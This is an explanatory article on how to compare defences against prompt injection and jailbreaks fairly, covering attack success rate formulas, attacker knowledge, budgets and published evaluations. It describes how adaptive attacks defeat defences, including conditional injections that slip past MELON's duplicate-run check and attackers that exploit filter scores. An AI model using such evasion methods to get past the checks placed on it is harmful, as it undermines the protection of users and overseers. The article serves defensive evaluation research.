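# Comparing defences of AI systems fairly: fixed attacker knowledge, fixed budgets and separate results for each defence version

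## What is compared when two defences are compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI assistants, takes in text and produces text. Its developer wants it to refuse certain requests, and its user wants it to act only on their behalf. Attackers try to defeat both aims. In a jailbreak, a user words an input so that the model does what its developer forbids, such as writing instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an e-mail, a web page or a file. An AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as search or mail) that reads them during an ordinary task may then act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks by whose intent the attacker defeats, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

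According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agents are open to injection because they receive the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data as one input, with no clear separation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of an attacker's message that could get a model inside an e-mail client to forward certain e-mails to the attacker's inbox.

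A defence is everything that protects the system under test: the model's training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its filters and their thresholds, and the permissions of its tools. Prompting defences take the fewest resources. Spotlighting wraps outside text in markers and tells the model not to obey anything between them, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks, as with Meta SecAlign, or place a separate classifier before or after the model to block suspicious inputs and outputs. A smaller group of defences relies on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming data, and treats the data as hostile if the model fails. Designers can also limit what an agent is allowed to do. Since no current mitigation offers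 full protection, NIST suggests designing for the case where an injection succeeds, for example by splitting the work among models with different permissions.

### From attacks to a percentage

Testers measure a defence by attacking it. The unit of testing is a scenario, which consists of a user task, a simulated environment and one attacker goal. In AgentDojo, a test framework that CAISI extended, the agent gets a legitimate task, encounters data containing an attack, and counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. An attempt is one complete try at a scenario, starting from a freshly reset environment. It may take several queries, which are calls to the defended system. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed.

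The obvious follow-up is: share of what? Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, list three formulas that all go by the name ASR. Let $D$ be the set of scenarios, $N$ the number of attempts at each, and $I_{d,n}$ equal 1 if attempt $n$ at scenario $d$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. One formula averages over all attempts:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempts}} = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I_{d,n}$$

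Another counts a scenario as breached if any attempt at it succeeds:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{scenarios}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n} I_{d,n}$$

The remaining formula is the same as the one for scenarios, except that it takes the maximum over variants of an attack instead of over repetitions. With 100 scenarios, ten attempts at each and 30 successes in 12 of the scenarios, the attack success rate is 3% of attempts and 12% of scenarios, and both figures are correct.

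The gap can be far wider. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants sent attack e-mails to a simulated mail assistant. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the main phase fully succeeded. But in the setting where the assistant used GPT-4o-mini and the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another e-mail, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, and about 17% beat all the defences at once.

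### A mailbox and two defences

Suppose a company wants to protect an AI assistant that reads and searches its user's mail and can send messages. Engineers build a simulated mailbox of invented correspondence that includes a confidential message. The attacker can place an e-mail in the mailbox, and wins if the assistant sends the confidential message to an outside address. Defence A consists of a cautious system prompt and a filter on incoming mail. Defence B uses a model with extra training against prompt injections, plus a second model that checks outgoing messages. The engineers write 100 scenarios, which differ in the user's task, the contents of the mailbox and the message the attacker wants. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% for A and 1% for B, both as shares of scenarios.

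B may be no safer than A, even though it looks five times as safe. Suppose each attempt against either defence has an independent 1% chance of success, and the attacker had five attempts at each scenario against A but one against B. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt. For $p = 0.01$, that is 4.9% against A and 1% against B, so two equally good defences would produce this summary. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to 90 attempts, where a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60%.

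A reader can't correct the comparison by dividing A's rate by five, either. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to several models. Vicuna, an older open model, complied on 58% of the goals within 5 queries and on 98% within 80. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 5% to 9% over the same range. The effect of extra tries depends on the system, so a tester has to run them to measure it.

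Unequal knowledge can produce the same summary. A's attacker may have known how the filter worked and revised each e-mail after seeing the result of the last one, while B's attacker sent a static attack set, a fixed list used unchanged against every system tested. An attacker who changes their attacks in response to the defence is called adaptive, and the difference in results is large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of both kinds of attack against the same defences on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest ASR, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. CAISI found a bigger gap on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest attack that testers had developed against that model succeeded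 81% of the time.

The two tests may also have used different mailboxes. In A's test the attacker's e-mail always reaches the model. In B's test the assistant has to find it by search first, so B's 1% depends partly on the search engine. In *PIArena* (2026), a platform for running many defences through many benchmarks, defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others. Abdelnabi and colleagues report attack success rates against GPT-4o of 0%, 20% and 22% on three earlier benchmarks and 58% on attacks from their contest. For Meta SecAlign, the rate was under 5% on older benchmarks and 32% on the contest attacks. The attacks changed along with the environment in these cases, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the environment alone, but they show why two defences can't be ranked by taking one figure from each test. NIST describes the same problem in older branches of machine-learning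 security, where differing assumptions and methods leave published results "routinely incomparable".

### What the percentage estimates

The most careful treatment of the problem, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), starts from the distinction statisticians routinely make between an observed rate and the quantity it estimates, which is what people want to compare. The claim "A is less safe than B" is about attacks that nobody has run yet, so it goes beyond a test result such as "the attacker breached 5 of these 100 scenarios".

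Stating that underlying quantity requires a threat model, which generally means a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues write theirs as a triple $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. They develop it for jailbreaks, but it also applies fairly easily to the mailbox.

The success criterion $s$ defines what counts as a breach, and the judge in the actual test only approximates this ideal verdict. If the criterion is vague, testers can report very different success rates for the same attacks. In the main phase of the e-mail contest, about 7,200 submissions evaded the defences and made the assistant call its mail tool, but only about 3,000 of them had the right address and the right content. A tester who counts any outgoing mail as a leak would report more than double the rate of one who also requires the right address and content.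 A criterion can also be precise but useless, such as a rule that a response is harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

The distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ is the population that the scenarios stand for. For the mailbox, it might be all the confidential messages that an attacker would plausibly want from an office worker. The 100 scenarios are a sample from it and may be unrepresentative. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten "harmful" requests about political activities in one well-known jailbreak study and found that complying with one of them would clearly break the provider's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless, so a high success rate on that list is little evidence of danger.

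The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ specify what the attacker knows, what budget they have and how they may work. The definition also needs a rule for combining many tries at each goal into one verdict. If any of these changes, the percentage estimates a different quantity.

The paper derives two requirements that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. In the paper's analogy, a clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive and 40% of patients on the standard one. If both figures refer to three years, this is evidence for the new treatment. If the new treatment's figure refers to two years and the standard treatment's to three, the comparison is close to worthless, since patients in the standard group have to stay alive longer to count as survivors. Adding patients would only make the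 estimate of an irrelevant difference more exact. No medical journal would accept this, yet the paper reports an equivalent case in a published comparison of jailbreaks, where one method had a single try per goal and the other 392. A summary that compares A after five attempts with B after one has the same fault.

The second requirement, measurement validity, is that each observed rate must measure the quantity it stands for. The obvious failure is a judge that makes more mistakes on one defence's outputs than on the other's. Contamination is harder to notice. If a team tests a system on a benchmark, the developers train the next version on that benchmark's contents, and the team repeats the identical test, the second result partly reflects memorisation.

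So an identical procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it is not always necessary either, since a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, under one common definition. Similarly, a fair comparison of defences A and B gives the attacker the same information, allowance and goals against each, but an adaptive attacker will use them to send different e-mails to A and to B. Sending both exactly the same e-mails, which is the most natural idea of fairness, is unfair if those e-mails are well-known attacks that B's developers used in training.

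The framework does not specify which test conditions to choose. One company might care about an outsider with five tries, and another about a well-informed attacker with five thousand. A could do better under one threat model and B under the other, and both tests could be right. A low ASR also does not make a defence good overall, because side effects and cost matter too. An assistant that refuses to open any mail would leak nothing from it, but could not help the user with it.

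### Can it be broken, how much work is it, and which is better

Much confusion about unequal conditions comes from running three questions together.

The simplest question about a defence is whether it can be broken at all. One verified success shows that it can, whatever method or resources the attacker used, so defences don't need to be tested under equal conditions. Nasr and colleagues took this approach with 12 published defences. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one and assumed ample computing power. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, where the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They say that they did not study how hard each defence is to break, and that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences because each test followed the original paper's setup. If attacks succeeded 71% of the time against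 one filter and more than 90% of the time against another, those figures alone don't show that the first filter is stronger. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attacker may have given up too early.

As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a successful attack does not establish how much effort it takes to break a defence. To measure that effort, the tester must specify the attacker and the unit of effort, but does not necessarily need a second defence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attack campaigns ran for 500 rounds, and the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds before they collapsed. They would have held throughout a 200-round test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks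 when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

Judging which of two defences is better requires equal conditions, even when the figures measure attackers' effort. In the e-mail contest, teams made an average of 89 submissions before they first beat the text classifier and 506 before they first beat a language model acting as a detector. Because both figures come from the same contest under the same rules, they are far more useful than figures from two different papers. However, the averages exclude teams that never succeeded. If more teams gave up against the harder defence, the true gap in effort is larger than the one reported.

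### The conditions to fix

Before the engineers testing the mailbox can use the 5% and 1% figures to rank the two defences, they have to give both attackers the same knowledge of the defence they face and the same feedback from it. They also have to set a budget, which is the most an attacker may use on a scenario, in a named unit such as attempts, queries, tokens, money or hours. Both tests have to use the same environment, including the tools, the mailbox and everything else the assistant reads and changes during a test (the mock state).

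A comparison also has to specify the version of each defence, meaning one exact configuration of everything that protects the system. For the second phase of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues updated the classifier, the detector models and several prompts, and added input cleaning and a blocklist, all at once. Attack success rates fell, but the researchers say they cannot tell how much each change contributed.

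The fifth condition is the tuning data, meaning the attacks that the developers of A and B had when they trained their models and set their filters. The relevant unit is the attack family, a group of attacks that work on the same principle, because rewording a known attack, however many times, does not prepare a defence for a new principle. If B's developers tuned on the families in the test and A's did not, B's 1% applies only to families that B was tuned against.

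## Fixing what the attacker knows

MELON, one of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, protects an agent by running it twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless instruction to summarise whatever the tools returned. An agent that is only summarising doesn't need to send an e-mail, for example. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from instructions hidden in the data, so MELON flags it.

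Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with a search program in which a language model writes an injection and revises it based on the agent's reaction. Without any information about the defence, the program succeeded 76% of the time against an agent running on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers then simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge of the MELON paper and code. The program quickly found conditional injections, which take effect in the ordinary run but not in the summarising one, and the success rate rose to 95%.

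The defence did not change between the two results. If a ranking compared the 76% for MELON with an informed attacker's 90% against a rival defence, MELON would rank higher because its attacker knew less.

### What white-box and black-box mean

Researchers usually reduce the attacker's knowledge to a label. Nasr and colleagues use three, based on access to the model under attack. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights (the numbers learned in training), the internal states and the gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change any value inside the model. A black-box attacker with scores can send any input and see the resulting numbers, typically the probability the model gave each possible next word. An output-only black-box attacker sees just the final text, or the final class if the target is a classifier.

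A filter's confidence scores are useful to an attacker because they show progress. If the filter blocks one draft with 99% confidence and another with 61%, an attacker who sees the scores knows to keep working on the second, which the blocks alone wouldn't reveal.

Other authors define the levels of attacker knowledge differently. In the survey *SoK* (2026), black-box attackers see the model's responses, including refusals, revise their prompts, and may practise on substitute models of their own. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) use "black-box" for an attacker who knows far less in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that generates injections automatically. Their attacker learns only whether an injection succeeded, and does not know which defence the agent has or whether it has one. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a defence against injections, first considers a "grey-box" attacker, who knows the system's architecture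 but not the defence's settings, and then one who knows the full algorithm and every setting.

The three labels also describe access to a model, and a defence is usually more than a model. The attacker who beat MELON 95% of the time knew the defence completely but treated the model as a black box, using a search program that worked from the agent's actions rather than gradients. Ma and colleagues describe the whole 12-defence study as the work of a white-box attacker with full knowledge, but the study's own account is more precise. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, an optimised system prompt called RPO. They attacked that one and three others with reinforcement learning, where an attacking model trains on a score for each try, and the remaining eight with the search program and human contestants. This mixture of attacks can show that defences are breakable, but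 ranking the defences requires more uniform attacks.

### The record to write before testing

No label is precise enough for someone else to repeat the test. The engineers with the mailbox need a written record, which they complete before either test starts and apply to both. It might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the mailbox test |
|---|---|
| Weights, code and system prompt | No weights. The attacker reads the system prompts of A and B and the code around the models. |
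| Description of the defence | Two pages on each defence, under the same headings. |
| Signals returned | Whether the confidential message arrived, and any refusal or other reply from the assistant. No filter scores and no view of the model's reasoning. |
| Earlier attacks | One public collection of known attacks. No transcripts of attacks on A or B. |
| Test scenarios | The attacker's goal in each scenario, but not the user's request or the rest of the mailbox. |
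| Attacking model | Name, exact version, settings and full instructions. For human attackers, their number, experience and briefing. |

MELON is the clearest example for the second row. Most of the other rows also have published measurements, which vary considerably in size.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* compares attackers that can read the defending model's reasoning with attackers that can't. The attacking model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 150 queries for each of 100 scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon, it breached 8 scenarios with the reasoning visible and none with it hidden. Two weaker defenders swapped ranks between the two settings. With the reasoning hidden, the attacker breached 30 scenarios against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 27 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it visible, the counts were 32 and 39. Gaps of three and seven scenarios could easily be chance, so this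 is weak evidence that visibility reverses rankings. Still, a tester who didn't record whether the reasoning was visible couldn't tell which ranking applied to which attacker.

Notes from earlier attacks can matter much more. The attacking agents in the same experiments can consult a database of strategies that have worked before. Gemini 4 Argon breached 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash when the database was kept empty, and 95% when it grew with each success during the test. The researchers also tested a frozen database that they had filled by attacking an older Gemini. It barely helped Argon (66%), but it tripled the success rate of a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 9% to 27%.

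If the database grows during testing, the attacker knows more by the hundredth scenario than at the first, so the result depends partly on the order of the scenarios. A tester may reasonably choose a fixed or a growing database, since real attackers learn as they go. But the attackers of A and B have to start with the same notes and meet the scenarios in the same order. Nothing that one attacker learns may reach the other, or the defence tested second will face a better-informed attacker.

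Testers easily overlook the attacker's knowledge of the test scenarios, because they have that knowledge themselves and tend to pass it on without noticing. Ma and colleagues' attacker must write one injection that works whatever the user asks, and sees only the total number of successes. When they let the attacker see the result for each user request and adapt to it, the attack success rate on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's adaptive tests as using a "deliberately permissive threat model", because the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers typically don't know the deployment they are attacking.

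The attacking model, in the last row, can decide the result. In the *Agent Swarms* experiments, three successive versions of Gemini Flash each failed to breach Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 queries. Argon, attacking a copy of itself, breached 13 of 100. Averaged over seven defending models, the success rate was 58% with the oldest attacker and 77% with Argon. The effect is not always that large. When Ma and colleagues used three different models to write their injections against one filter, the rates ranged only from 24.9% to 28.0%. There is no way to tell in advance how much the choice of attacking model will matter, so "an automated adaptive attacker" is not an adequate entry. A comparison that used last year's attacking model on A and this year's on B would have to be rerun.

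### Freezing the attacker and letting the attacks change

The record fixes the attacker's information, procedure and resources. The attack strings can differ between defences, because the procedure generates them against each defence separately.

The engineers run the same attacking model against A and B, with the same instructions, starting material and kind of feedback. Against A, the model may work on making the e-mail look harmless to the incoming filter, but B has no such filter, so there it may work on disguising the outgoing message instead.

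Fixing the attack strings instead of the attacker's knowledge measures only resistance to those strings. On GPT-4o-mini, the standard hand-written injection from the AgentDojo benchmark never succeeded against PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious sentences. Ma and colleagues' attacker, who didn't know that PIGuard was there, succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Nasr and colleagues report a larger jump for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, from rates as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% with the search program. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already warned of this problem in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where their adaptive attacks got past each of eight defences more than half the time.

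A fair comparison fixes the rule for what the attacker is told, but it must still let the attacker adapt to each defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers who go beyond fixed lists of attacks often take a generic attack algorithm from earlier work and run it without adapting it to the defence's design. Their own reinforcement-learning attacker was always given the methods section of the paper describing the defence, so the rule stayed the same even though the text differed each time.

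The procedure should also allow the attacker to fall back on old attacks. Ma and colleagues forbid this because they want to measure what newly generated injections add. As a result, their adaptive attacker sometimes does worse than the fixed one. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the hand-written injection succeeded in 58.6% of cases and the generated ones in 52.4%. They point out that a real attacker would use whichever worked better. It is therefore more sensible to rank defences by the higher of the two success rates.

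Even when every system faces the same attack strings, those strings can reflect more knowledge of some systems than of others, because people wrote them to attack particular systems. Anthropic's system card compares Claude Opus 5 with rival models on 1,130 injections from a contest in which people attacked leading models in 28 scenarios. Anthropic warns in a note to the results that the figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are "not directly comparable", because that model had been a target in the contest.

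Contestants could test a draft attack on Gemini and improve it when it failed. Some attacks on the list were therefore refined against Gemini, but none were refined against Opus 5, which came out months later. Anthropic doesn't say which way this tilts the comparison, but it most likely makes Gemini look weaker than it would against attacks developed on another model. The company selected attacks that transferred well between models, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. An attacker with 15 tries from this list has a 2.0% chance of breaching Opus 5. That result is evidence of how well Opus 5 resists attacks developed on other models, and much weaker evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who targets it directly.

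Anthropic also tested its own models without their additional safeguards, but tested the rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference probably favours the rivals, if anyone, but nobody outside those companies knows exactly which defences were in place for the rivals' results.

In the mailbox example, the engineers can compare A and B fairly by running the adaptive attacker separately against each. If they want a shared list of attacks, they can collect it without targeting either defence. Collecting equal numbers of attacks against each defence is a workable compromise if they report the results for the two halves separately.

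### Equal knowledge of unlike defences

When A and B work in different ways, "the same knowledge" can mean two things. Equal disclosure lets the attacker read about each design in the same depth, while equal feedback gives the attacker the same kind of information after each attempt. Suppose A's incoming filter returns a confidence score with each verdict, and B's outgoing checker only blocks or passes. Under full and equal disclosure, A's attacker sees the scores, and B's attacker has none to see. Equal feedback requires hiding A's scores, so that both attackers learn only whether an attempt was blocked or passed.

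I would be wrong to treat either as fairer in general.

Whether to give the attacker A's scores depends on who can see them once the product is in use. If outsiders can, a test that hides the scores makes A look stronger than it is, because leaking them is one of A's weaknesses. If only the company's engineers can, an attacker who has the scores is an insider, and the result should be reported as an insider attack. To give both attackers similar information, the engineers can also show B's attacker the probability that B's checker, a language model, gave to "block". If they can't tell what outsiders will see, they should run the test both with and without the scores.

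Two studies gave attackers different amounts of feedback, but the gap between their success rates is only weak evidence that more feedback helps. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the filter's confidence score and verdict, and it beat PIGuard 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ma and colleagues' blind attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. The studies also used different models and scenarios, and the search program had up to 800 queries, while the blind attacker had six rounds of revision.

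Ma and colleagues ran the controlled version of this test. They gave their own attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, and the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. According to them, when the attacking model was told that the filter had caught its earlier attempts, it concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that no longer got the agent to act. They report single runs and say that they don't treat small differences as findings, so the fall may not be robust, but the extra information produced no gain. A real attacker can ignore unhelpful information, so when a program does worse with more information, the fault lies with the program. The engineers can allow for this by running the informed attacker with and without the extra signals and counting the higher success rate, as long as they settle on that rule beforehand and use it for both defences.

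The attacker should know how a defence works but not its secret key, and the tester should draw a new key for every attempt so that the attacker can't learn it by repetition. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a hidden key and fails if the attacker has that key, so a test that reveals it measures nothing of interest. MELON's summarising instruction is harder to classify. It works partly because attackers don't know it, but it is a fixed sentence in published code, so it belongs to the design and the attacker should see it. If MELON's developers made every customer generate a private instruction, that instruction would be more like a key, and the tester should treat it as one.

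Feedback can also leak a secret that the tester thinks is safe. The reinforcement-learning attacker that beat Data Sentinel trained on a score that included how improbable the secret key was under the model doing the check. An attacker who sees only the output would not have that score.

Researchers can unintentionally let the attacker practise on the final version of some defences but not others. Two of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, Progent and DRIFT, use a second language model to plan or police the agent's actions. To save money, the researchers used a cheaper model in that role while the attacker was searching for attacks, and GPT-4o for the reported results. The attackers of the filters practised on the same filters that were used for the reported results. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their attack success rates for Progent and DRIFT are therefore lower bounds. On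 GPT-4o-mini, their attacker succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent and 28.0% against the filter PIGuard. Progent probably is the stronger defence, but part of the difference may be due to the attacker having practised against a different second model.

Open weights raise a similar problem. Suppose anyone can download A's filter, while B's model runs only on its maker's servers. An attacker can then test thousands of drafts on a private copy of the filter without e-mailing the assistant. If the company wants to know which product is safer to install, it should give A's attacker the weights, because real attackers will have them. If it wants to know whether filtering is a better approach than extra training, it should supply the weights for both products or for neither.

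### Kerckhoffs's principle and the limited attacker

In computer security, the attacker is traditionally assumed to know almost everything about the system. This assumption comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, which is usually stated as the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues adopt the principle so that a test reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of the attacker, and they apply the same reasoning to computing power.

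The practical argument for the principle is that designs become known. Researchers publish them, employees change jobs, and attackers can work out a lot by probing. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design takes much longer. Keeping attackers ignorant also seems to protect systems less than one might hope. An attacker with no knowledge of MELON still defeated it 76% of the time. In the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell contestants that defences might be present, yet in every scenario at least one contestant succeeded. The contestants knew less than many attackers do, but they had better feedback because they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues still recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence.

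Ma and colleagues argue for testing against a limited attacker. They accept that a full-knowledge attack is a valuable stress test of whether a defence can be broken in principle, but think a company also needs to know what a more ordinary attacker can do. Their attacker is anyone who can post text that the agent might read and can afford to rent a leading language model. They add that the 12-defence study is hard to repeat as a routine benchmark because it relied partly on people. Anthropic tests with well-informed attackers, but concedes that real attackers usually lack the same advantages and risk detection when they keep trying.

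There is also a statistical reason to use both fixed and adaptive attacks, which neither side stresses. On Llama-3.3-70B, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 99% against spotlighting, 100% against prompt sandwiching and 99% against the filter PromptGuard. These results can't be used to rank the defences because the attack nearly always succeeded. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed benchmark attack succeeded 0% of the time against every defence, but also 0% with no defence at all. Useful comparisons need an attacker of intermediate strength, which is hard to find without trying several.

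The disagreement is therefore mostly about which single number to publish, and a tester doesn't have to publish a single number. *MINE* already tests its defence at two levels of knowledge, and the MELON experiment amounts to a table with one row and two columns. For the mailbox, with invented figures for the share of 100 scenarios breached under the same budget, the full table might be:

| Defence | Outsider: learns only whether the message arrived | Informed: also has the design, code and system prompt | Insider: also sees scores and the model's reasoning |
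|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 24% | 41% |
| B | 8% | 11% | 13% |

Any single column would be misleading. The first makes A look slightly better, and the others make it look much worse. Comparing the columns shows that A depends heavily on its design staying unknown and that B hardly does. A company that bought A's filter from a well-known supplier should assume that attackers can study it, and choose B. A company that wrote its own filter and can replace it often has some reason to consider the first column, though it would be relying on nobody leaking the design.

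Each cell needs its own run of the attacker, starting without notes from the other cells. Some cells will stay empty. An independent tester can't inspect the code of a proprietary filter such as Google's Model Armor, for instance, and so could fill in only the first column for it. An empty cell is better than a number from another study, where the attacker may have known something different. If the engineers can afford only one column, the informed attacker is probably the best choice for a defence they expect to keep for years, because one leaked document can make the outsider's results out of date.

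## Fixing what the attacker may spend

The table of attacker knowledge for the mailbox assumes the same budget in every cell, but two budgets can be equal in one unit and very different in another. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods, several of which took a single response from the target model for each request. One of these, DeepInception, puts the request into a science-fiction story from a fixed template. Another, GCG, adds a string of odd-looking characters to the request and uses the model's gradients to improve the string. These two methods have equal budgets if a tester counts only responses, but GCG ran for 250 steps with 512 candidate strings at each, so it used up to 128,000 candidates to get its one response.

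### Units of budget

Testers can count at least seven things, and every count leaves something out.

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Calls to the defended system, which its operator could notice or charge for | Work done elsewhere, and the length of each call |
| Attempts | Fresh chances to succeed | How many queries each chance took |
| Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) | The length of all exchanges, including those with the attacker's own models | Price differences between models, and gradient calculations |
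| Computation | Searches on the attacker's own hardware | Work inside rented models, which the tester can't measure |
| Money | Most of the costs above, in one figure | Changes in price, and whatever the attacker gets for free |
| Human hours | Skill and invention that programs may lack | Differences between people |
| Accounts lost to bans | The risk of detection | How strictly the operator polices accounts |

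The choice of unit can change a success rate fourfold without any change in the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants wrote injections against 13 models. Participants could try an attack in a chat, see how the agent responded, and then submit the attack for a verdict. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The paper reports the rate per chat, which is the better choice because the chats that nobody submitted were practice on the system under attack.

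Human hours are the natural unit for a contest like this, but one person's hour is worth much more than another's. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, averaging roughly 4,800 chats each, while the other 414 averaged about 80.

A ban can end an attack long before the attacker runs out of money. Luo and Han mention that providers may apply stricter filters to flagged accounts, and give this as one reason for not testing the strongest proprietary models. The attacker in the mailbox example doesn't need an account with the assistant's provider, so the nearest equivalent to a ban is the company blocking the attacker's sender address.

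For the mailbox, attempts are probably the best main unit. Each attempt is an e-mail that a real attacker would have to get into a real mailbox, and the company can estimate how many could arrive before somebody noticed. The engineers should also cap the queries in each attempt and the attacking model's tokens, and publish all three counts.

### What uses up the budget

Nguyen and colleagues recommend saving every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries. They also recommend separate counts for calls to the target, calls that write prompts, calls to judges and gradient calculations, so that readers can combine the counts to suit their question. To enforce a limit, however, the engineers have to decide before the test what counts towards it.

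Attempts made while practising on A or B should count towards the attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker needs 500 attempts against A to work out an e-mail that then succeeds at the first try in 40 scenarios. Counting one attempt for each scenario makes A look much easier to break than it was, and counting 501 for each makes it look much harder. Allowing a development budget for each defence and a separate budget for each scenario is clearer. In the contest, one template worked with minimal changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant, who had to invent the template only once, contributed every attack of that type.

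The attacker's use of its own models needs a separate limit, the same for both defences. Offline optimisation, such as GCG's search on a private copy of a model, should also have a limit, set in hours on a named type of hardware. But any call to A or B counts as a query, whatever the attacker uses it for. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the target model not only answers the requests but also rephrases them and checks for refusals, so it receives more calls than the limit of 25 responses per request suggests.

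A call that never reaches the defended system because of a network error should not count towards the attacker's budget, and the attacker should repeat it. A call that the defence blocks counts as much as any other. During the contest one model, Meta's SecAlign-70B, was temporarily unavailable, and its count of successful attacks stopped rising. If the organisers had logged each error as a failed attack, the model would have looked safer than it was. Timeouts are harder to classify. If B's outgoing checker is so slow that calls expire, the delay is part of how B behaves, and the retries should count towards the attacker's budget.

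The attacker's budget excludes calls to the judge that gives the final verdict. If the attacker consults a judge to decide what to try next, those calls count as calls to the attacker's own models. Nguyen and colleagues advise using different judges for the two jobs where possible, because a search can find ways to score well with a judge without producing anything useful. They disclose that one model did both jobs in parts of their study.

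A run should stop at the first verified success or when the budget is used up. Continuing after a success doesn't change the share of scenarios breached, but it can change the share of attempts that succeed. If an attack works on the second attempt, the success rate for that scenario is 50% if the tester stops there, but 2% if the tester continues to 50 attempts without another success. Stopping early without a verified success is a bigger problem. An attacking program that quits when it makes no progress will use less of its budget against the defence that hinders it more. A program that stops when its own judge signals success will sometimes stop on a false alarm, with most of its budget unused.

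The engineers also have to decide whether attempts left over from one scenario can be used in another. If they are ranking defences by the share of scenarios breached, unused attempts should lapse, because carrying them over would exaggerate the weaker defence's weakness. Suppose each of the 100 scenarios comes with 50 attempts. Against A, the attacker breaches 60 scenarios after ten attempts each, which frees 2,400 attempts and raises the limit in the other 40 scenarios from 50 to 110. Against B, the attacker breaches only ten scenarios, also after ten attempts each, and the leftovers raise the limit in the other 90 to about 54. The attacker would then get about twice as many tries at each of A's hard scenarios as at each of B's. A shared budget is reasonable for estimating how many messages one attacker could steal in total, because real attackers do move on from targets that resist them.

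### The best of 392 responses

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues for comparing an attack given 392 tries with one given a single try. The method from Huang's team, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks each next word. They took eight responses under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B. For GCG, they optimised a string for 500 steps, took one response and reported 0.31.

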